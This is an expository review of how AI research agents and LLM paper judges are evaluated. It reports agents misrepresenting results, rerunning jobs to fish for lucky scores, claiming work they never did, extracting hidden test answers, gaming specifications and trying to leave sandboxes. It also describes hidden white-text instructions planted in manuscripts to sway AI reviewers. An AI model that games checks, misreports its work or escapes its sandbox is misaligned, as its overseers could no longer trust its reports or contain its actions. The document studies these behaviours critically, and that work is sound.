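Researchers have known about several biases in these judges for years. Ding and colleagues recount that the order of two answers can change which one a judge chooses, and that longer answers tend to score higher. Judges also give higher scores to their own writing. They favor text that is more predictable to them, and a model's own text is predictable to it almost by definition. Early work found that strong judges agreed with human preferences about 80% of the time on chatbot answers, which are much easier to assess than research.

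Different judges reach very different verdicts on whole papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. Four rated 80 to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two, Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet, did so for 7 to 17%. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of submissions. The reviewers also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between them ranging from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

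A developer can't tell which judge is right by running each one twice and checking whether its ratings agree. The two most consistent reviewers changed their rating of a paper only 5 or 6% of the time when they reviewed it again, but one was among the four lenient reviewers and the other was the strict Sonnet.

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR submissions and compared their scores with those of human reviewers. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores. They were also much higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude against 4.3 for the human reviewers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most of twelve models also rated papers higher than people did.

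In the conference's real reviews, human scores also predicted acceptance better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71%. Some of this gap may exist because a typical paper had more human than AI scores to average.

Other results are more favorable to the models. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR submissions, and all three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. None reproduced the difference human reviewers saw between ordinary accepted papers and those good enough for a talk. In *PRAIB* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human panels about as well as the humans agreed among themselves, with agreement scores of 0.36 for ICLR papers and 0.26 for NeurIPS papers, compared with 0.34 and 0.24 for people. All four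 scores are far below 0.667, the level that *PRAIB* treats as reliable.

An LLM judge may match a typical human reviewer and still be a poor measure of quality, because human reviews are so noisy. It may be good enough to sort hopeless papers from plausible ones. But claims that an agent's work has reached the level of a top conference depend on finer distinctions, and the evidence that LLM judges can make them is weak.

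AI reviewers do better when judged on the quality of their individual criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, a GPT-5.2 agent scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

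Two features of the comparison limit its relevance to evaluating research agents. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8, so the AI could stick to its strongest points. Also, all 82 papers were eventually published in journals. The study therefore shows that AI can write useful comments on good papers, but does not show that it would recognise a worthless paper written by an agent.

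Adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit, because averaging across a panel reduces random errors but not errors that every member makes. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. They also found 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share, including limited knowledge of a subfield's methods and a tendency to inflate minor issues.

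LLM judges seem to do best on narrow questions. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts and a model rated 226 specific points from reviews of seven papers on questions such as whether each point was sound and how serious it was. The model agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.624 against 0.597). The sample is small, but the result supports giving a judge a detailed rubric instead of asking for an overall score. But for open-ended research, someone has to write that rubric without knowing what the agent will find.

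### Optimising against the judge

In all these measurements, the judge is separate from the research agent and scores finished work, but many agents have a judge built in. According to Ding and colleagues, the original AI Scientist kept the drafts that its own automated reviewer scored highly. CycleResearcher went further and trained the paper-writing model with a paired reviewer's scores as the reward.

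This makes the judge's biases part of the goal. If the judge gives higher scores to confident phrasing or a familiar section structure, the writer learns to produce them, and the scores go up though the research may be no better. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper points out that optimisation exposes gaps between a proxy and what it is meant to measure. A judge that worked well on ordinary papers may therefore fail on papers written to score well with it.

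Baumann and colleagues measured a mild version of this. They gave a language model the source file of a paper and an AI review of it, and told the model to rewrite the paper. The rewriting was automatic and added no new science, but AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average.

That is a modest gain, less than half the 1.2-point difference between the GPT and Claude averages. But it took only one rewrite, and an agent working for days could repeat the process many times, though the experiment does not show how far the score would rise. Authors can also manipulate a judge directly by hiding instructions in the manuscript, for instance in white text on a white background. Ding and colleagues note that an agent optimising its score could find such tricks by accident, since the process reinforces any wording that raises the score.

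A built-in judge can remain critical of the work it reviews. In the runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the AI reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. This may be partly because those agents had not trained on the reviewer's scores. The final grade should still come from a check that played no part in producing the work. Using a different model for that check makes it only partly independent, because models from different companies share much of their training data and some of their preferences.

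### Expert graders

An expert with enough time can work out whether the evidence answers the question, which neither a hurried reviewer nor an LLM judge does reliably. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the graders were authors who had spent months on the same questions as the agents. They knew which shortcuts were tempting and which baselines mattered, and they could recognise a result that only looked new.

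Such grading takes a lot of expert time, and the team could cover only two papers. Even the narrower task of rating criticisms that others had written took the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study 469 hours, or almost six hours per paper. At that rate, an expert panel can't grade every version of an agent, let alone enough runs of each version to estimate its success rate.

The graders may also be biased. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Hiding who wrote the papers would help with the first problem but not the second, because the people who know a question best usually have a view on how to answer it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were bad enough for this not to matter, and they released one agent's paper and logs so that other experts can judge for themselves. The same bias could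 still decide the grade of a borderline paper.

Experts are least reliable when they judge an idea before anyone has tested it. Ding and colleagues describe two studies by Si and colleagues. In the first, from 2024, specialists in language processing rated an AI agent's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, without knowing which were which. In the 2025 follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and the ones that had seemed most novel did not hold up. An evaluation that grades only the proposal can therefore reward an agent for sounding original.

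Experts also make mistakes when judging finished work, as they did in TheoPhysEval. Calculations settled the disputes there, but no calculation can settle whether an expert was right to reject an open-ended paper for a poor choice of measure. The best available substitute is a second expert, who costs as much as the first.

### What outsiders can check

Graders also need access to the materials behind a result. Among the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, code was available for 83% and prompts for 71%, but only 38% had released execution traces or random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices. Without seeds or traces, an outsider who reruns the code and gets a different answer often cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or just lucky. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs, so the share of systems that outsiders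 can reproduce may be lower than 38%.

Developers of 16 systems (67%) disclosed how they chose the results they reported. For the remaining third, readers cannot tell whether a result was typical or the best of 20 attempts.

Ding and colleagues warn that some of these figures are less reliable than others. One person classified all the systems from their full papers. A second person reclassified ten of them and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released material, but on only 60% each for how results were selected and how novelty was checked, and 50% for how autonomous the system was. The second person read only the abstracts, which rarely mention such details, so the disagreements do not show that the original labels were wrong, but nobody has confirmed those labels either. The figures for code and seeds deserve more trust than those for selection and novelty, though all of them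 are rough because they cover only 24 systems.

The developers' own evaluations rely heavily on the lower levels of the ranking. In a slightly larger group of 26 works, 65% used human experts, 62% benchmarks or task scores, and 62% an LLM reviewer. Only two (8%) tested their results in a laboratory or in real use.

Nine of the systems use their results to choose the next step, where an undetected error can do the most damage. Seven of these rely on an internal score or metric, and for an eighth, the developers published no evidence that the feedback works. Only the ninth, CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that does not use a language model, chooses its next experiment based on an outside measurement.

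## How well do agents answer open research questions?

Several groups gave agents open research questions in 2026 and examined the results closely. The agents could run long series of experiments and write them up with little help, but their papers rarely satisfied the experts who had set the questions. Researchers disagree about why the papers fall short and what this means for whether AI systems will be able to do AI research on their own.

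### Two shadow evaluations

The most detailed evidence comes from the shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026. In these evaluations, researchers grade an agent's attempt at the central question of their own unpublished paper, so the agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training.

The team ran two of these tests on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was the personality run, and the other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, such as hospital records. TabPFN reads a set of labelled rows and then labels new rows without further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows come from a different population. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but stays silent when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to exploit something specific to this type of model.

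The TabPFN and personality runs used the same model and scaffold, and each had a $3,000 model budget and six days. The human authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be enough.

On the TabPFN question, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap", because the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that none could work. The paper also recommended an alarm that used only the model's outputs. Nguyen thought the alarm largely copied published methods. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in data to 0.60 on real ones, compared with 0.5 for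 guessing.

Nguyen gave the paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject", and David Africa gave the personality paper 2, a "reject". Neither thought the decision was close. Both complained that dense writing obscured the important points, even though the team had already asked the agents for a more readable version.

Both graders also praised the literature reviews and the hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments that the agents had run without trouble. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Later, when a result on a second model seemed to overturn its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

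The personality run produced a minor finding that interested Africa. Earlier research had shown that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on the style of such answers, without the harmful content, does not have this effect.

### Where the agents went wrong

The team spent over a hundred hours on the logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by two team members. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures: agents judge poorly what makes research publishable, respond uncreatively to problems with the design, fail to back out of dead ends, have poor awareness of resources, and lose track of explicit instructions during long runs (instruction drift).

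The poor judgement was clearest in how the agents tested their ideas. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on a small synthetic or hand-picked dataset, dropped it when the result was weak, and repeated the process with the next one. A small test can miss a real effect, so this procedure tends to discard good ideas along with bad ones and end with the least interesting idea on the list. Africa noticed the pattern during the personality run and wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".

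The agents received ample warning of fatal flaws from their AI reviews, but the reviews listed these flaws next to minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was much more lenient than the other reviewers and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

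Neither agent started over, though both could have given the original question to a subagent with no knowledge of the failed attempts. They used subagents all the time for other jobs. The instructions may have contributed. They required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had failed, so a negative result was the easiest way to comply.

They also stopped with most of their model budgets unspent. The TabPFN agent left 59% and the personality agent nearly two-thirds, so the two runs used a little over $2,000 of the $6,000 available. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing are poor at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour.

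Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its prepaid credit for the best reviewing tool it had.

These five failures overlap a lot. An agent that drops a promising idea after one weak experiment and never returns to it could count as a failure of judgement, creativity or backtracking. The team members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned poorly or couldn't let go of an early conclusion, so the descriptions of what the agents did are more reliable than the explanations of why they did it.

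### How much two papers can show

A better scaffold or a stronger model might have avoided some of this. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, and by the time it began testing one at a larger scale, it had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. The experiments were again too small, and the draft made no new contribution. The agent did find and use a dataset with real changes in it, something the first agent had mostly avoided.

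This suggests that leaving money unspent is specific to one model or scaffold, and that pacing is the more general problem. Kirgis and colleagues' claim that the rerun failed in the same way depends on their own reading, because they report no score for it from the original authors.

After the pilot runs, they also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and fixed none of the basic problems. More time might not have helped either, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and very little to the number of experiments. However, the human authors had spent months on their papers and used far more compute.

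The researchers' own expectations are another possible source of bias. The paper discloses that some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to happen soon. One member co-authored the original TabPFN paper and helped review the agents' work. Before the runs, the team surveyed twelve collaborators about their expectations. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", with answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Most expected the agents to get stuck in loops of errors they could not fix, and most expected them to report results selectively. The team found neither, which is some reassurance that the log readers did not just see what they expected to see.

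Two papers are a very small sample. If agents had a 30% chance of success per paper, both would still fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so the rejections alone are only weak evidence against the survey. The low scores and detailed logs are more informative than the number of rejections. Agents could still do better on other research questions, especially incremental ones.

### Ideas or execution?

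Kirgis and colleagues attribute the problem to their agents' judgement and creativity, since the agents completed all the engineering. An October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that having the right idea would not have been enough.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can independently find an improvement as large as one in a recent human paper. The human paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen it. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

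Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure was 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Their results could therefore show whether they were able to use the idea, but not whether they would have had it themselves. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original score.

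Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as Garikaparthi and colleagues had concluded from ResearchGym with older models. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) reports similar trouble with a chain of six agents covering the stages of a research project. Three of the four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, partly because the agents drifted from the planned method when it proved hard to carry out. The fourth led to a paper accepted by a venue that required AI systems as first authors.

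These findings conflict less than they appear to, because "execution" covers two kinds of work. Agents are now good at the operational kind, which includes renting machines, fixing crashes and running hundreds of jobs. The other kind is getting a method to work, which means noticing that a result looks wrong, guessing why, and deciding whether to fix the code or drop the idea. An agent that abandons SDPO after several failed experiments makes much the same mistake as one that abandons a good hypothesis after one small test.

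InnovationEval is limited because it covers only one technique, which had already succeeded. Nobody knows how many human researchers with the same budget and starting point would have found something as good, and many human projects also come to nothing. The result for Fable 5 may also understate what Anthropic's models could do, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

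### Papers that claim too much

Epoch AI's agents also described their results misleadingly. When they stopped making progress, both reran nearly identical training jobs and benefited from the luckiest result. This can make a useless method look good, because the best score from ten runs of the same training job will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. Owen and Bye report that both models recognised the problem in their reasoning. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

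*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found unsupported claims on a much larger scale. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, to propose follow-up questions to their own papers. One of the resulting 15 questions was how much hardware noise a particular quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. For each question, the scientists approved a list of conditions that a good follow-up had to meet, and the agents could see the list from the start.

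Nine agents each wrote a paper on each of 15 questions, for a total of 135. They had a machine with eight high-end GPUs for six of the questions and a 16-core processor for the rest. There was no time limit, and when an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times unless it judged its work complete. The agents still averaged only about 14 hours per paper.

An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked the papers, code and logs against the conditions for integrity, completeness and scientific success. No paper met all of them, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity, usually because they claimed work that the agent had never done, didn't match the code, or reported numbers that contradicted the logs. Only three agents wrote papers that passed the integrity check: GPT-6 Astra with 11 out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4.

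An agent can fail this check without lying. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied nine research agents on an open benchmark that appears to be the same one, and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A simple search of the agent's files for each reported number would therefore accept almost all of the unsupported ones, so someone has to trace each number to the result it supposedly describes.

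The count of 114 failures also depends on the judge. One failed condition was enough to fail a paper, and some honest human papers would probably fail under the same rule. The judge was also one of the nine contestants, and it got the best score. *Beyond fabrication* also reports results from a second judge, which ranked the agents' developers in the same order on a sample of papers but passed twice as many papers as the first. If that held for all 135 papers, about 93 would still fail, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that most of these papers are unreliable, though the exact number is uncertain.

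An experiment on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints, seems at first to contradict this. Between August and November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, mostly about language models. People chose the broad themes and set the budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and criticised one another's work. Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the average scores out of ten:

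| Criterion | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead on matching claims to evidence seems to conflict with the integrity failures that Lee and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the alphaXiv judges rated the text of the papers, while Lee and colleagues' judge also had the code and logs. A paper can contain many careful caveats and still report a number from the wrong run. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that the alphaXiv researchers also found that when reviewers relied on the text alone, agents often overstated null findings and missed errors in their code. One laboratory started a journal whose AI reviewers reran the experiments and caught flaws that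 reviewers of the text had missed.

The scores may understate the gap in novelty. In a separate comparison, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. When agents could choose for themselves, they repeatedly chose small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

The agents corrected themselves in public. One posted a prominent correction to its headline result as soon as it found the mistake, and agents acknowledged negative results as often as positive ones. But as in the shadow evaluations, they were willing to report null results and still claimed too much for them. The TabPFN paper made this error.

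### Why only some studies found cheating

Kirgis and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. They read the raw model calls and all the code and found no significant cases. If anything, the agents did the opposite. When the evidence went against their initial claims, they gave them up, even though those claims would have been easy to promote. GPT-5.6 Sol also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

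The logs contained the two safety problems mentioned earlier: the committed access token and the five false reports by subagents. The main agents caught the false reports, but they had been explicitly told to double-check, so the runs do not show whether they would have caught them without that instruction.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved very differently in other evaluations. METR (2026) tested it on software tasks in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model also inflated its results in Epoch AI's test, and only 6 of its 15 papers passed the integrity check by Lee and colleagues.

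One possible reason for the difference is how success was measured. METR and Epoch AI used a score that the model could raise without doing the intended work. In a shadow evaluation, the closest thing to a score was the opinion of the AI reviewers, and there was no hidden answer to steal. If so, agents may be more honest on open questions because there is less to exploit. But this comparison depends on a single shadow run with Sol, and METR notes that the wording of the prompts can also change how often a model cheats.

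The definitions differ too. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, while Lee and colleagues also counted careless mistakes. All 15 of Opus 4.8's papers failed Lee and colleagues' check, though the same model had shown no significant reward hacking in the shadow evaluations. The TabPFN paper might also have failed it. Nguyen noticed that its main text and appendix described completely different statistical tests, the sort of mismatch the integrity rubric penalises. An agent can therefore write an unreliable paper without intending to deceive.

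### Results with newer models

The shadow evaluations mainly used Opus 4.8, which is now several releases old. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but newer models have already overtaken these too. More recent evidence has to come from other kinds of test.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. People graded the work against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also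 preferred their own output to better work by humans.

These tasks are shorter and more varied than a research paper. In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) included graphic design as well as planning research projects. The best models in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's did not improve. An average can also hide what matters most to a user. For example, a research plan that meets 80% of the requirements is of little use if it leaves out the experiment that would answer the question.

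| Study | Newest models tested | Grader | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8; GPT-5.6 Sol in a rerun | Authors of the original papers | 2 out of 6 |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, without knowledge of the answer | Test scores, checked by researchers | 15% of the human gain |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, using scientists' conditions | 11 of 15 papers passed on integrity, none on everything |
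| Hong | GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 | People, by hand | 82% of the employee standard |

The four studies measure different things, so the last column can't be read as a trend. The best evidence of improvement comes from Lee and colleagues' study, where every agent faced the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on 6 papers, and its successor GPT-6 Astra passed on 11. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed on none, and Opus 5.5 passed on 4. Agents seem to be getting better quite quickly at accurately reporting what they did. There is less evidence that they are getting better at choosing what to do, since even the newest models Epoch AI tested still reused old ideas and stopped at their first attempt.

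### Does AI progress need open-ended research?

Someone could accept all of these results and still expect AI systems to speed up AI research a great deal, because agents have been very successful at improving fixed metrics and much of AI development consists of such work.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave an agent 11,000 hours on high-end GPUs to find a better mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. It beat the best mixture that people had found after more than 200,000 GPU-hours of comparisons and experiments. The agent also challenged some of their earlier conclusions and found flaws in the benchmarks.

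*An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a training program over two days and found around 20 that helped, for a combined improvement of about 11%. Andrej Karpathy, who had tuned the program by hand, said the improvements were real and that he had missed them. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 beat a record of 1.98 seconds for training an image classifier, which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not do. It also exploited the rules by following their wording rather than their intent.

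Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 speedrun attempts. The best recipes closed most of the gap to the human record by combining techniques similar to those in the literature. The company reports that when it asked agents for new ideas in an earlier experiment in May, they could not improve the baseline at all. People also intervened about 100 times during that experiment, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to stop them from breaking the rules or fixating on one method.

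People have long disagreed about whether combining known ideas is enough for rapid progress in AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the question in July 2025. Some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

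The essay in AI as Normal Technology takes the second side, at least for now. It predicts that agents will speed up progress on narrow problems such as efficiency, but won't cause an explosion in AI capabilities generally. It cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if agents made half of AI research 100 times faster, AI research as a whole would be only about twice as fast.

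The conclusion depends heavily on that share. If agents do 90% of the work, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 9, and if they do 99%, about 50. A ninefold increase in the pace of AI research would be dramatic even if humans still made every important judgement. The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but a company might shift effort towards what agents do well.

Researchers can also delegate only part of the work to agents. In the shadow evaluations, the agents got no scientific guidance after they started, so a bad decision in the first 14 hours shaped the remaining five days. A supervisor who looked at the first day's experiments might have noticed that the datasets were too small. AI companies already combine human and agent research in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a human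 two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

Such help would address the weakness in judgement only if the supervisor could trust the agent's account of its work. Owen and Bye had to check every result because the write-ups were misleading, and the misattributed numbers in *Beyond fabrication* came from papers that looked finished. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, it limits the overall speedup under Amdahl's formula, however fast the agent runs its experiments.

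## What would a safety evaluation of a research agent have to cover?

Researchers have built dozens of tests of whether AI agents behave safely, but few of them resemble a research project. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, none of them about research itself, and sorts them by ten kinds of risk. Nine focus on interactions between agents and seven on an agent's memory. Only three focus on harm to the agent's surroundings, and those are about robots, mostly in simulated homes. None focuses on robustness, which includes whether an agent stays safe when someone rewords a request and whether one early mistake leads to worse ones. In a project that runs for days, an early mistake has plenty of time to spread.

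Most of the benchmarks also don't measure whether the agent does anything useful. Twenty-four measure safety alone, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score. Twelve report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one checks whether agents refuse legitimate requests. ST-WebAgentBench, which has a combined score, counts a web task as complete only if the agent also followed the policies that came with it. Under that rule, the average completion rate falls by more than a third. An evaluation of research agents could similarly report the share of projects that end with a usable result and no broken rules.

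Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the resulting safety rankings (0.10 on a scale from 0, no agreement, to 1, identical rankings). GPT-5.4 rarely completed the harmful tasks that users requested in AgentHarm, so it scored 0.04, where 0 is the safest possible score. It scored 1.00, the worst possible, on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

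The figure of 0.10 probably overstates the disagreement. Ten models scored zero on one of the four benchmarks, so its ranking could hardly agree with any other. Every AgentDojo attack also succeeded against three models, which is surprising enough to suggest a fault in the set-up. Li and colleagues think the result is real because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but that similarity would not reveal a fault shared by all of them. Even so, refusing a harmful request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills, so a single safety score for a research agent would hide how well it does each.

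### Fixed rules and LLM judges

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, built safety rules into ordinary tasks. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, and 86 of them come with a list of forbidden actions. A program compares the list with the agent's tool calls and with logs kept by the services the agent used. The score for a task is

safety × (*α* × completion + *β* × robustness),

where *α* and *β* add up to 1, and robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later got to work. One forbidden action sets safety to zero, and with it the whole score, no matter how well the agent did the work.

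Ye and colleagues then tested whether an LLM judge could replace the grading program. They gave the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the program's code and the full transcript of each run, including every tool call. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the program found 27 safety violations. The judge missed 12 of them, or 44%.

Ye and colleagues present this as evidence against grading without a full record of what the agent did, but their follow-up test points to a different cause. When they also gave the judge the services' logs, it still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The program did better because it applied each rule mechanically, while the judge sometimes explained away the agent's behaviour. With only 27 violations, the judge's true miss rate could be from about 28% to 63%, and a stronger model might do better.

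The program can only find violations of rules that someone thought to write. For a research agent, these rules can cover which servers it may change, how much it may spend and whom it may contact. They can't fully cover misleading papers or dangerous discoveries, so a judge or an expert needs to read the log to find those.

Setting the whole score to zero also treats every violation alike. An agent that leaves a password in a private code repository gets the same score as one that deletes a colleague's data. Li and colleagues found that only two of 40 benchmarks weight harm by severity. A research evaluation should report the number of violations and how serious each one was.

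### Seven hazards and how to measure them

The table lists the main ways a research agent could cause harm without anyone intending it. A model could also sabotage research deliberately, which needs separate tests because the model would try to look harmless.

| Hazard | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| False or selective reporting | A paper presents the luckiest of ten runs as typical | Share of reported results that match the log, and share of experiments disclosed |
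| Exceeding access or spending | The agent uses a password it found in someone's files | Out-of-bounds actions per run that offered a chance for one, and spending above the limit |
| Harm to outside systems | Automated downloads overload a public database | Number and severity of events, and time until someone stopped them |
| Dangerous findings | A study of software turns up a flaw that attackers could use | Share of planted sensitive results that the agent reports privately instead of publishing |
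| Flaws passed to others | A released dataset contains the answers to a test | Share of planted flaws caught before release, and behaviour of models trained on the output |
| Lapses under pressure | The agent skips a required check to meet a deadline | Difference in rule-following when only the deadline or budget changes |
| Diffused responsibility | A subagent invents a result and no other agent checks it | Share of planted errors that a team catches, compared with a single agent |

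Most of these rates need a count of opportunities. An agent that never came across a password may have a clean record only because it had nothing to misuse. Twenty-six of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue give agents only a fixed, limited set of tools, which makes it hard to tell a safe agent from one with little power to do harm. Some attacks in another benchmark failed only because the agents could not carry out the attacker's instructions, a related effect that its developers call "security by incompetence". This protection could disappear as models improve.

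False reporting is the safety problem with the most evidence so far, mainly from Lee and colleagues, who found integrity failures in most of the papers they checked. It affects safety as well as quality because other people act on published results. Besides tracing a paper's numbers to the log, an evaluator can compare the experiments in the log with those the paper mentions. Evaluators need to count careless and deliberate errors separately because they have different remedies, though both can mislead a reader.

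### Access and spending

An agent can exceed its limits in two ways that call for different fixes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what an agent can technically reach, from permissions, which determine what it may do there without asking. An agent that deletes a shared dataset from its own workspace has violated its permissions, but the sandbox is still intact. If the agent gets onto the internet from a machine that should be offline, the sandbox has failed, and no approval rule can contain the agent. A single "security" score would not distinguish these failures.

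Anthropic tested how often its models try to leave a simulated sandbox when they cannot finish a task inside it. The tasks covered general software engineering, running computer systems, and data engineering and machine learning, so they are closer to research than the tasks in most safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave in 70% of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in 59%. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

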